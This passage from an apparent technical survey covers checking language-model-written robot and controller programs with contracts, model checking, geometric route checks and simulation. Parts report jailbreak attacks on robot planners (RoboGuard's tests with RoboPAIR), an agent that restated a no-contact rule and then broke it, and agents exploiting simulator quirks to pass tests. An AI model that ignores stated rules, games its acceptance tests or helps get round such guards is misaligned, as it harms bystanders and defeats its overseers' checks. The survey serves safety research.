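The invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ d. A solver must confirm that it is true at the start, that no pass breaks it, and that it gives the desired result at the end. When the loop stops, x is at least d, and by the invariant it is at most d, so x = d. This doesn't prove that the loop stops, which requires a separate argument that x keeps growing.

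Finding an invariant takes some insight, which language models can supply. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a model proposes an invariant, Z3 tests it, and any counterexample goes into the next prompt. This took between one and five rounds on 133 benchmark programs. A wrong proposal only wastes time, because Z3 rejects it.

The proof also treats numbers as exact, but Python rounds them. Adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. A loop that starts with x at 0 and adds 0.1 until x equals 1 would therefore stop in a model with exact numbers but run forever on the robot.

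Library calls are also difficult to check, because robot code calls motion planners, camera software and neural networks that a checker usually cannot step through. The checker can replace each call with a contract. *Soteria* (2026) handles nested plans for software agents this way. When one plan invokes another, the verifier uses only the inner plan's precondition and postcondition.

The check is only as reliable as these contracts. Suppose a program gets the distance to the nearest obstacle from the camera software. If the contract gives no range for this distance, the solver has to consider values such as −5 metres and may reject sound code. If the contract states that the distance is always correct to the centimetre, the solver will approve code that fails in fog. Contradictory contracts are worse, because every conclusion follows from a contradiction and the solver would find no violations.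 To prevent this, *Soteria* checks that at least one possible state satisfies everything assumed so far.

### Unknown states and wrong models of actions

Symbolic execution needs a starting state. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), some plans for a simulated cooking robot failed at the first step because the model had not stated that the robot's hand was empty, or where the robot was. If the checker assumes the hand is empty, it may accept a plan that will fail. If it leaves the hand's state open, the solver finds a counterexample in which the hand is full and rejects the plan, perhaps needlessly. NeSyRo's probes can supply the missing facts, but they take time and move the robot, and their results can go out of date, for example if somebody locks the drawer again a minute later.

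Even with the right starting state, the check relies on a model of what each action does. Li and colleagues note that a verified program can still act unsafely if an action's real effect differs from the modelled one. They cite a study by Rui and colleagues of learned skills in simulated household tasks. One picking skill succeeded in 96.5% of trials on its own, but an agent that chained skills together completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. A major cause was that one skill often left the scene in a state where the next could not work. A symbolic model might miss such a problem if, for example, it records that the robot is holding a pot but not that the pot is tilted.

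Program C has a similar weakness. The proof assumed that the robot instantly reaches 1 m/s and instantly stops. Suppose it accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s². It then covers 0.25 m while speeding up, 5.5 m at full speed and 0.125 m while braking. The total is 5.875 m, which is 12.5 cm short, and the contract allows an error of only 5 cm. If the engineer adds both rates to the model, the solver will find the error before the robot moves. But the braking rate has to be right, and it may change with the load and the floor.

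## Checking the order of operations with state machines and model checking

A loop can give a program infinitely many paths, and symbolic execution then needs an invariant that somebody has to find. Model checking needs no such invariant for many rules about order. It automatically searches every behaviour of a finite model, and a loop in the program leads back to states the search has already visited. A person or a tool must first reduce the program to a finite number of states.

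### Writing the rule

Take the rule "never drill before the part is clamped". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, treats a run as a sequence of steps and describes what must hold at which step. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
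| X p | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it |
| p W q | As above, except that q may never come, in which case p holds forever |

The literal version of the rule is

¬drill W clamp

where "drill" and "clamp" are true at the steps that send those commands. The choice of W over U matters. With U, a program that neither clamps nor drills would break the rule, because U requires the clamping to happen.

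This formula still accepts a program that clamps the part, releases it and then drills, the weakness noted earlier in transition constraints. To exclude that program, the rule has to start afresh after every release:

(¬drill W clamp) ∧ G(release → (¬drill W clamp))

Both formulas are safety properties, meaning any violation is visible after a finite number of steps. "Every clamped part is eventually released", or G(clamp → F release), is a liveness property. No unfinished run can violate it, since the release might still come. A model checker can still detect a violation by finding a loop in the model that the program could repeat forever without releasing the part.

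### From the formula to a forbidden path

Software can translate an LTL formula into an automaton that reads a run one command at a time. Three states are enough for the stronger rule:

| Current state | After `clamp` | After `release` | After `drill` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (start) | Clamped | Open | Violation |
| Clamped | Clamped | Open | Clamped |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

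Suppose that a language model writes this program for a part with holes on both sides:

```python
clamp()                      # 1
while holes_left():          # 2
    drill()                  # 3
    if next_hole_on_back():  # 4
        release()            # 5
        turn_over()          # 6
release()                    # 7
```

The finite model of this program has eight states, one for each line and one for the end. It leaves out the position and number of the holes, so the checker can't determine the results of the tests in lines 2 and 4. Instead, it explores both possible results each time it reaches one of these tests.

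The checker then runs the program model and the rule automaton side by side. Each state of this product is a pair, such as "line 3, clamped", and there are at most 8 × 3 = 24 pairs. The search starts at line 1 with the clamp open and finds this path:

(1, open) → (2, clamped) → (3, clamped) → (4, clamped) → (5, clamped) → (6, open) → (2, open) → (3, open) → violation

The program drills the first hole, releases the part to turn it over, and drills the second hole without clamping the part again. A test on a part with holes on only one side would miss this error. Adding `clamp()` after line 6 removes every path to the violation. The search covers every reachable pair, so the result holds for any number of holes.

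The simplification can also cause false rejections. For example, a program might clamp the part only `if n > 0` and later drill only `if n > 0`. The program is safe if n doesn't change in between, but a model that lets each test come out either way includes a path that skips the clamping and still drills. An engineer can prevent this false rejection by having the checker track whether n > 0, which at most doubles the number of states.

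### Model checking a robot's Python program

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, applied this approach to robot programs from a language model. Their method has five steps:

1. The designer lists the robot's functions. Sensing functions such as `pedestrian_observed()` return true or false, and action functions such as `velocity_publisher()` make the robot do something. Each function corresponds to a proposition that the rules can use.
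2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the tests, receives the functions and a task and writes a Python program.
3. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree. Fixed rules then convert the control structures and calls in the tree into small automata and join them. The method cannot convert a structure for which it has no rule.
4. The method combines this automaton with a model of the surroundings in which any combination of sensor values can follow any other, so a pedestrian can appear or vanish at any step.
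5. The model checker NuSMV searches the product for a violation. A program that passes may run, and a program that fails comes back with a counterexample.

In one demonstration, a wheeled outdoor robot had to turn right at an intersection under the rule

G(pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity)

which forbids a driving command in the step after the robot sees a pedestrian. The language model wrote two programs. The first stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again, and the counterexample was a second pedestrian who arrived after the stop. The second program passed. When the team ran both on the robot, the first drove while a pedestrian was in view and the second turned safely.

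Another robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and could ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. The first program failed because someone could take the backpack and answer "no", and the robot would then ask the next person for a backpack that was no longer there. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this case.

They also wanted to avoid checking long programs as a whole. Their theorem states that a sequence of verified programs is safe if each program obeys the rules and no violation arises at the step where one hands over to the next. This is true for all the rules in their tests, which relate events in the same step or in two neighbouring steps, but it can fail for rules that relate events further apart. Suppose the rule is "after a release, do not drill until the part is clamped again". Program 1 clamps, drills and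 releases. Program 2 moves the arm and then drills. Each obeys the rule by itself, and the handover from "release" to "move" is harmless, but together they drill a loose part. They overlooked this case in the published proof. A checker can handle it by starting program 2 with the rule automaton in the state where program 1 left it.

The team also fine-tuned the language model on 100 programs that had passed the checker. The probability that a new driving program obeyed the rules rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent, though including a single worked example in the prompt gave about the same result. On two other robots with different rules, the average improvement was 30 percent. These figures don't measure whether the programs completed their tasks.

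These experiments are dated, because current models write much better code than GPT-4o-mini. Later work has extended the idea to richer rules. *Soteria*, discussed in the previous section, checks plans with branches before a software agent carries them out. It verifies that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the domain's policies. These policies can also require that different steps concern the same object. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has flown no part of that same reservation. The drilling automaton above does not track which part each step acts on, so it would accept a program that clamps part A and drills part B.

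Over 207 tasks, *Soteria* had no policy violations with any of four language models, while the alternatives obeyed the policies in at most 93% of tasks. A monitor also blocked forbidden calls while the programs ran, so this result doesn't show how many violations the advance check would have prevented on its own.

### Rules for the scene at hand

In the 2024 method, a designer had to write every rule in terms of the robot's functions. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) had already let people state rules in English. GPT-4 translated each sentence into LTL, and an expert checked the formula. An automaton then followed the robot's actions, blocked any that would break a rule, and passed the reason to the planner. In simulated household tasks with up to five rules, the planner broke no rules when experts had corrected the formulas. With uncorrected formulas, it obeyed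 the rules in 84% of runs on one type of task and 94% on the other. With the rules only in its prompt, it obeyed them in 54% to 62% of runs. On a Spot robot with up to ten rules, the safety rate was 100% with Safety Chip and 34% with the prompt alone. The perfect scores are partly a result of the test design, because the automaton that blocked the actions also defined what counted as a violation.

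RoboGuard, by Ravichandran and colleagues, starts with three much vaguer rules from the designer: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It also receives a description of the robot's functions and, during operation, a map of regions, the paths between them and the objects in each.

A language model applies each rule to the current map and writes the result in LTL. If the map shows a chemical spill in region 3, for example, the formula might be G ¬goto(region_3). This model does not receive the user's request, so a user cannot persuade it to drop a rule. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" and translates them into a Büchi automaton, which can also describe infinite runs. It feeds the planner's proposed actions into the automaton one by one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safety formula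 in place of the plan. The proposed plan is a single sequence of calls without branches or loops, so RoboGuard needs to follow only one path.

The team tested seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, each with ten wordings in three environments. When they asked for the behaviour directly, the planner's own safety training stopped nearly all attempts. A standard jailbreak template succeeded in 82.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 0.9% with it. The drop from 92.3% to 2.3% mentioned in the previous section was for RoboPAIR, an algorithm that searches for effective wordings. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's formulas and the robot's map, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts without RoboGuard and none with it. The finding that RoboGuard blocks no safe tasks is based on only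 ten tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the safety formula, so their failures came from formulas that were incomplete or wrong. In some scenes, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the team also made the model's output more random.

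The formula also depends on the map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore without limits. Once the robot had detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot from driving into them. It would not have written this rule for a person whom the camera system missed.

### Assumptions and guarantees

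A rule can fail because the robot misbehaved or because something it relied on did. ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, introduced in September 2026, keeps the two apart with assume-guarantee contracts:

C = (V, A, G)

V is a set of conditions that software can test, A is an assumption about the environment, and G is what the agent guarantees while A holds. G here is a formula, not the operator "always". For the drill, A might be that the clamp's sensor never reports "open" and "closed" at once, and G might be that the drill runs only while the sensor reports "closed". If the sensor gives contradictory readings, the monitor reports a broken assumption instead of a program error.

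Both formulas use a version of LTL for runs that end, and ContrAgent translates each into an automaton. Before each tool call, the monitor tests the conditions in V, advances the automata by one step, and blocks the call if it would permanently violate A or G. A liveness rule such as "confirm every refund" stays pending until the session ends. The monitor then reminds the agent of the rule and records a failure if the agent still does nothing.

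This design can also check limits on continuous quantities, even though finite automata cannot do arithmetic with them. Ordinary code compares the number with its limit and passes the automaton only "true" or "false". The comparison needs an actual value, so it works during a run or on a recording but not for a program whose values are still unknown.

In one test, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled customer service requests in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. "Safety" in the table is the share of forbidden requests that the agent or its guard correctly blocked:

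| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model as guard | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the safety rate fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The benchmark supplies its procedures as structured conditions, which are unusually easy to turn into contracts. All four benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used test software agents, not robots. A robot's movement takes time and may need to stop halfway, unlike a refund request, which is either blocked or carried out, so the results show little about how well the method would control a robot.

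### Generated code for industrial controllers

Code for programmable logic controllers is well suited to model checking. A controller repeats a fixed cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs the program once and updates its outputs. Engineers often write this code in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal.

LLM4PLC, from 2024, combined a language model with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and relied on a user to guide the repairs. The survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this raised the code's pass rate from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC automated the process with several cooperating agents. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones, according to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). The benchmark had only 23 tasks. *AutoPLC*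 (2024), which repairs code using compiler messages, reached 78% on the same benchmark.

*SemaPLC* compares all three methods using 2026 models on a larger benchmark of 117 tasks. The model checker nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV, graded the finished code. The table gives the share of tasks passed:

| Method | Average of seven models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
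| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC without its tools and instructions | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

A "pass" here requires only 80% of a task's properties to hold. The tasks have about five properties on average, so a program could break one of five and still pass, even if that property was meant to prevent a collision. But properties that the checker could not decide counted as failures. In a separate set of programs, the checker could not decide any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. This is a serious gap because many machines use timers to coordinate their movements.

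*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether such checks lead to programs that work. It connected generated code to simulated conveyors, grippers and lifts, and ran each program under several conditions, such as with faster or slower devices. All methods used GPT-5.5, which on its own completed 61.1% of the 473 test cases, compared with 57.9% for LLM4PLC and 52.9% for Agents4PLC. The differences could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that model checking improved the code.

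One reason is that the check rarely finished. In Agents4PLC, a language model derives properties from the task description, and nuXmv has up to two minutes to check them for each candidate program. The results for its 100 final programs were as follows:

| Result of the model check | Programs | Cases completed in simulation | Cases with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties verified | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
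| Property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| Property true only vacuously | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 of 354 |

A property is vacuously true if the situation it describes never arises. For example, a program that never drills satisfies every rule about drilling. The programs that violated a property did as well in simulation as those that passed, which suggests that some of the properties were wrong or irrelevant. But the groups contain different tasks, and the checker probably finished mainly on the simpler ones, so the table cannot show how useful a successful check is.

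LLM4PLC's checker accepted only one plan out of 100. The language model wrote the model of the plan that the checker examined. Because that model wasn't derived from the final code, the one acceptance didn't cover the program that ran.

One program passed Agents4PLC's check but could not finish its task. It had to put a workpiece on a receiver, but it waited for the receiver to confirm receipt before opening the gripper. The receiver could confirm only after the gripper had opened, so the machine waited forever. The program passed because the properties it was checked against contained the same misunderstanding.

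A correct set of properties can also be too small. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated program that should have shifted a row of four bits by one place. It copied them in the wrong order, so the new first bit overwrote all four. After a reset two scans later, the outputs were correct again. The program would satisfy a property about the outputs after a reset, and only a property about the shift itself would catch the error. Chen and colleagues compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan, rather than using a model checker, and found that 84.0% of the generated programs compiled but only 72.1% behaved correctly.

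### What the model leaves out

The timeouts in *PLCWorld* reflect how quickly the number of states grows. In the 2024 method for Python programs, n sensing functions give 2ⁿ possible states of the surroundings, with a transition between every pair. Ten functions give 1,024 states and about a million transitions, and twenty give about a million states and a trillion transitions. Combining these with the states of the program and the rule multiplies the total again. A single 16-bit number in a controller can multiply it by 65,536. The hard motion tasks in *PLCWorld* have 128 inputs and outputs on average. If each could only be on or off, they would allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

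NuSMV and nuXmv can represent large sets of states as formulas instead of listing every state. This makes many big models manageable, but some still take too long to check. Kim and colleagues ran nuXmv with a five-minute limit on the 63 LLM4PLC models that had timed out, and 61 timed out again.

An engineer can shrink the model by leaving out details that aren't in the rule. The drilling model omits the depth, so `drill(5)` and `drill(500)` are the same step. This makes the search easy, but the engineer then has to check the depth separately.

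The model also assumes that `clamp()` clamps the part. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the workpiece, although every command came in the right order. It is safer to write the rule about what the sensors report:

G(drill → clamp_sensor_closed)

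The program then has to read the sensor before drilling. If the model lets the clamp take any number of steps to close, a program that relies on a fixed delay will fail the check. The proof still assumes that the sensor is right and that a closed clamp holds the part firmly. It also contains no geometry, so it cannot rule out a collision between the drill and the clamp.

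## Checking planned motion by geometry and simulation

Suppose a robot has to put a carton of orange juice into a basket, and a wine bottle stands nearby. The plan `pick(juice)`, `place(juice, basket)` meets every symbolic precondition, because the gripper is empty before the pick and holds the juice before the placement. A model checker would approve the order too. But if the arm reaches for the juice in a straight line and the bottle is in the way, the robot knocks the bottle over. The symbolic conditions don't include the bottle's position or the gripper's width.

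Contact depends on shapes and positions throughout the motion. Let R(q) be the region of space that the robot and anything it holds occupy when the joints are at angles q. While the joints follow a path q(t) from time 0 to time T, the robot passes through the swept volume

V = ⋃ R(q(t)), for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

and it misses an obstacle O only if V ∩ O = ∅. A contract can include the condition "the path is clear", but a checker then has to calculate whether it holds, or rehearse the motion in a simulator.

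### Testing a route against a box

Comparing exact shapes is slow, and a camera rarely captures them. A checker can instead enclose an obstacle in a box, enlarge the box by a safety margin, and test whether the planned route enters it.

As an illustration, take a bottle 8 cm wide and 30 cm tall, centred at x = 30 and y = 0. With a margin of 12 cm to each side and 5 cm above, the enlarged box runs from 14 to 46 cm in x, from −16 to 16 cm in y, and up to 35 cm in height. The gripper is to move from a = (0, 0, 20) to b = (60, 0, 20). The points on this route are

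a + λ(b − a) = (60λ, 0, 20), for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

and they are inside the box when 14 ≤ 60λ ≤ 46, which means from 23% to 77% of the way. The checker rejects the route. If it had tested only the start and end points, it would have accepted it, since both are outside the box. SafeGate's plan check, which examines only the states between actions, has this weakness.

At a height of 36 cm, the empty gripper can pass over the bottle. But if it carries a carton whose lower edge hangs 15 cm below it, that edge is at 21 cm and hits the bottle. The checker therefore has to include the held object after every grasp. *CarryOn* (2026) represents the held object as a set of points that move with the gripper. It also allows the contacts that a task needs, which are those with the target, the surface beneath it and the destination, because a checker that didn't would reject every grasp.

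### The agent that restated the rule

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a coding agent would keep clear of an obstacle if told to. It used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced AEGIS, a filter that adjusts a robot's commands as it moves. SafeLIBERO adds an obstacle, such as a mug, a milk carton or a wine bottle, to 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The obstacle is close to the target object at Level I and on the natural path at Level II. Xu and colleagues ran each of the resulting 32 tasks with ten random seeds, for a total of 320 episodes per version of the agent. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm at any point. Contact with anything else in the scene does not count.

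The agent could call skills stored from earlier tasks, and it could also call a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Its prompt prohibited touching the obstacle. The agent identified the obstacle and restated the rule in its reasoning, but then usually took the shortest route anyway. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, it moved the obstacle in 210 of the 320 episodes.

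SafeHarness adds two procedures to this agent. It divides the task at each contact, such as a grasp or a release, and plans a new route for every part. A segmentation model, which marks each object's pixels, supplies boxes for the target and the obstacle. The agent proposes a route as a series of waypoints. Software outside the language model rejects it if the gripper or the held object would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent must propose another. The same check applies to each segment during the motion. If the gripper gets too close or stalls more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, the arm halts and the agent plans again from there.

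The route ends just above the target, because a 12 cm margin would often make it impossible to grasp an object beside an obstacle. A contact procedure covers the remaining descent. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle, the procedure chooses the approach direction farthest from it. If no direction is clear, it turns the gripper so the fingers open alongside the obstacle rather than towards it, and lowers any held object straight down.

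The results with GPT-6 Astra were as follows:

| Version of the agent | Goal achieved | Obstacle not moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| Model and skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With the contact procedure | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| With the route procedure | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| With both (SafeHarness) | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

Compared with the agent that had only skills, SafeHarness raised task success by 31.2 percentage points and collision avoidance by 57.5. The route procedure contributed more than the contact procedure, even at Level I. Xu and colleagues explain that a tall object such as a bottle sweeps through the surrounding space as soon as the robot lifts it.

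Skills alone made the agent more dangerous. At Level I, they cut the share of collision-free episodes from 50.6% to 19.4%. The agent had learned them in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged. At Level II, the model alone also looks safer than it was, because it often failed before it reached the obstacle. Using a newer model didn't help either. With skills but no harness, GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions less often than GPT-5.5, which avoided them in 43.8% of episodes. SafeHarness raised GPT-5.5's share of collision-free episodes to 86.9% and its task success from 56.2% to 78.8%.

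### What the comparison isolates

The agents with and without SafeHarness had the same model, tools and skill memory, so the harness accounts for the difference. But besides checking routes, the harness locates the obstacle, selects the side from which to grasp, and requires the agent to plan ahead in waypoints and replan after a rejection. Xu and colleagues did not test a version that planned routes without checking them, or one that checked routes without replanning, so the effect of the check alone is unknown.

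The rise in task success suggests that the planning help mattered, since a check that only blocks motion cannot make more tasks succeed. AEGIS can adjust the commands of the learned policy it protects but cannot propose a different route. It lowered the policy's success rate from 54.3% to 46.3% on the tasks with two goals, although it raised success on the other three groups of tasks.

The paper also does not report how many routes the check rejected, or how many of those would have been safe. A 12 cm margin might leave no permitted route in a crowded cupboard.

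The published percentages imply that SafeHarness with GPT-6 Astra still moved the obstacle in 26 episodes. Twelve of these were at Level I, and the robot achieved its goal in ten of them, so a test of only the final result would have passed those ten. In the other 14, at Level II, the robot also failed the task. Another 44 episodes failed without a collision.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check tests only one condition on an approximately measured scene. It covers the gripper and the held object, so the forearm could still hit something. In tasks with two goals, the second part reuses the obstacle's box from the first, which would be wrong if the obstacle had moved in between. SafeHarness has to find the obstacle in camera images. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same benchmark but reads obstacle positions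 from the simulator, so its results leave out camera errors.

On a real arm, Xu and colleagues tested only GPT-5.5, on two tasks with 20 trials each. The robot had to put a can or a bottle on a plate, with one obstacle beside the object and another on the path. The harness raised task success from 27.5% to 65.0% and collision avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5%. With the harness, the robot still hit an obstacle in 7 of 40 trials. Each collision happened either after the route had passed the check or during a contact that the harness had planned.

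### PRoC3S and the search for safe values

A box test can determine whether a gripper clears a bottle, but not whether a grasp will hold or a stack of blocks will stand. A physics simulator can test these as well. PRoC3S, which Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the PRoC3S*, introduced, was an early system that used one to check programs from a language model. The model left some numbers in its program open and gave a range for each. This is a simplified version of a program for putting a green block in a bowl:

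```python
def plan(scene, dx, dy):
    x, y, z = scene["bowl"].position
    return [pick(scene["green_block"]),
            place(x + dx, y + dy, z)]

ranges = {"dx": (-0.04, 0.04), "dy": (-0.04, 0.04)}
```

The system then searched for values θ, here dx and dy, that satisfy

∀i, ∀c ∈ C: ¬c(sᵢ(θ))

where sᵢ(θ) is the simulated state after step i and c is true if that state violates a constraint. The constraints covered the arm's reach, collisions, the stability of each grasp and the stability of each placed object. PRoC3S drew up to 1,000 random samples, or 10,000 for drawing tasks, and ran each resulting plan in the simulator until one passed.

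In one example, an orange block lay on top of the green one. Every sample failed because the gripper hit the orange block. PRoC3S reported the most common violations and the step where they occurred, and the model wrote a new program that moved the orange block first.

With GPT-4, PRoC3S succeeded in an average of 73% of runs across ten simulated tasks, compared with 46% without this feedback and 22% for *Code as Policies*. Each task had only ten runs. PRoC3S relied on the language model to ensure that a plan achieved the user's goal. The simulator did not test this, so a drawing of the wrong shape could pass if the arm hit nothing.

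The team also made 20 attempts on a real arm. The search found an acceptable plan in 19 of them, and the robot completed 14. The other five plans had passed the simulator but ended in a failed grasp or a collision. In MIT CSAIL's *Teaching a robot its limits to complete open-ended tasks safely*, Eric Rosen, a researcher who was not involved, says that the method ensures "verifiably safe and correct actions". But the paper itself does not guarantee that an accepted plan is correct, or that the search will find a plan when one exists.

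### What a factory simulator catches

PRoC3S used simulation to complete a program. Engineers can also use simulation as an acceptance test that finished code must pass before it runs on the robot. The LLMCap2Skill study informally used Gazebo this way and caught the mapping programs that drove the robot into obstacles.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the test for ABB's industrial arms in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*. A language model writes the program in RAPID, ABB's programming language. Software checks the program's structure and content, uploads it to RobotStudio, ABB's simulator, and runs it on a virtual controller. The software then returns error messages, joint angles and object positions so the model can correct the program.

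In one case, the arm used a suction cup to place boxes on a pallet. The program released each box at a height set for 100 mm boxes, which put the cup 40 mm above the top. With 200 mm boxes, the same height put the cup 60 mm below the top, inside the box, and the box did not come free. The text checks missed the fault because the code was well formed and the arm could reach every position. The simulator caught it because the test's postcondition applied to the box itself rather than to the release command, and required the box to stop moving with the tool and stay near its place on the pallet.

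A second program had to stack 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid. Its first two versions failed because some positions were out of reach. The third placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range, a fault that depended on how the arm had turned during the earlier movements. After another correction, the program finished the pyramid. The study is good evidence that simulation catches faults that text checks miss. But it didn't use a physical robot, so it doesn't show how many approved programs would fail in a real factory.

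### From a simulated pass to a real robot

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call a simulated pass that fails in reality a false clearance, and define its risk as

FCR = P(fails in deployment | passes in simulation)

In a test on smart-home lights, the simulator passed all 240 trials, but a camera recorded 42 failures (17.5%). Each failure lasted less than a second, so a test of the settled state would have missed it. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case both could run, so it added no evidence. Robot arms are very different from lamps, but brief delays matter for them too, as in the earlier example of a lift that rises before the gripper has closed.

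For robot programs, Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a simulated pass transfers. One of the most detailed measurements comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESET*. A person demonstrates a task once on a real robot with two arms. A coding agent rebuilds the scene in a simulator. Another agent practises there with each of four kinds of robot in turn, and develops a separate program for each by revising it after failures. Each finished program then runs unchanged on the real robot it was developed for, with no language model involved. Together, the programs succeeded in 223 of 280 real trials. The table compares these results with PRoC3S and with two systems from Li and colleagues' survey, Agentic RSR and ReSkill:

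| Programs | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| PRoC3S | 19 plans passed | 14 of these 19 succeeded |
| Agentic RSR | 10 tasks solved | 8 of these 10 solved |
| ReSkill | 72 of 80 trials | 62 of 80 trials |
| RESET, xTrainer (the demonstration robot) | 97% | 73 of 80 trials (91%) |
| RESET, two Franka arms | 96% | 76 of 80 trials (95%) |
| RESET, ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 trials (76%) |
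| RESET, Unitree G1 humanoid (four tasks) | 84% | 13 of 40 trials (33%) |

Only the first two rows cover the same plans or tasks in both simulation and reality. Their false clearance rates are 20% to 26%, but the samples are very small. The other rows compare overall success rates.

The humanoid did so badly because the simulation held its lower body still. On the real robot, a balance controller shifts the body whenever the arms move, and the program does not correct for this. Fine contact can cause an even larger gap between simulated and real performance. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by the CaP Team in which a program for plugging in a charger, developed only in simulation, failed every real trial because it could not grasp the plug.

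Sun and colleagues also recreated the exact layout of each real trial in the simulator for two of the robots. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials on xTrainer and 90% on LIFT2. Always predicting success would have been right in 91% of trials on xTrainer and 76% on LIFT2, so the simulator added little information about xTrainer and considerably more about LIFT2.

### Testing the simulator

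Small errors in the rebuilt scene can make an acceptance test reject programs that work or accept programs that don't. Sun and colleagues introduced errors on purpose and compared the results with those in the correct scene, which was also simulated. When they made the objects 10% to 20% larger, good programs failed at least half the time in 12 of 18 cases.

A false acceptance occurred in a cup-stacking task. With the table 2 cm too low, the agent's initial program happened to release the cups at the right height and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent found nothing to repair. In the correct scene, the programs from three such attempts succeeded in only 18% to 20% of runs, compared with 96% for a program produced by practising there.

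RESET tests the scene before practice begins. It replays the joint movements from the demonstration, and if the simulated gripper misses an apple that the real one picked up, something in the scene is wrong. It also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with the camera images. This test flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that made good programs fail, and it flagged no correct scene. It also flagged 21 of 26 errors that had done little harm, so an engineer might spend time correcting scenes that were good enough. It did not detect any wrong values for mass or friction. Practising with varied masses and friction raised one program's success rate with an object three times as heavy from 10% to 100%, but another program still failed every time.

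Real trials can correct the simulator further. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent first develops a set of robot functions in simulation, then gets five trials on the real robot. After each trial, it runs the same program in the simulator and adjusts the simulation until it reproduces what happened. It then tests several repairs in simulation before the next real trial. The final programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials, compared with 2 of 30 for a method that transferred programs straight from simulation. The tasks included folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The agent decides how far to trust each simulated result, so a failure in simulation does not automatically keep a program from being tried on the real robot.

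An agent that can practise on its acceptance test may also learn the simulator's quirks. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents tend to treat a simulator as a complete description of the task, and may rely on internal variables or contact behaviour that a real robot lacks. RESET guards against this by hiding the scoring code and the simulator's internal state from the program, which receives only camera images, joint readings and similar data. The final test runs only once, on object layouts the agent has never seen.

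RESET's scoring code checks where the objects are at the end and whether they have stopped moving, so a program that knocked over a bottle on the way could pass. Li and colleagues cite SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark of learned robot policies in which 38% to 56% of successful runs on simulated kitchen tasks broke at least one safety rule. A simulator can record every contact during a run, but the acceptance test needs a rule for which contacts are forbidden.

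## Isolating the process that runs the code

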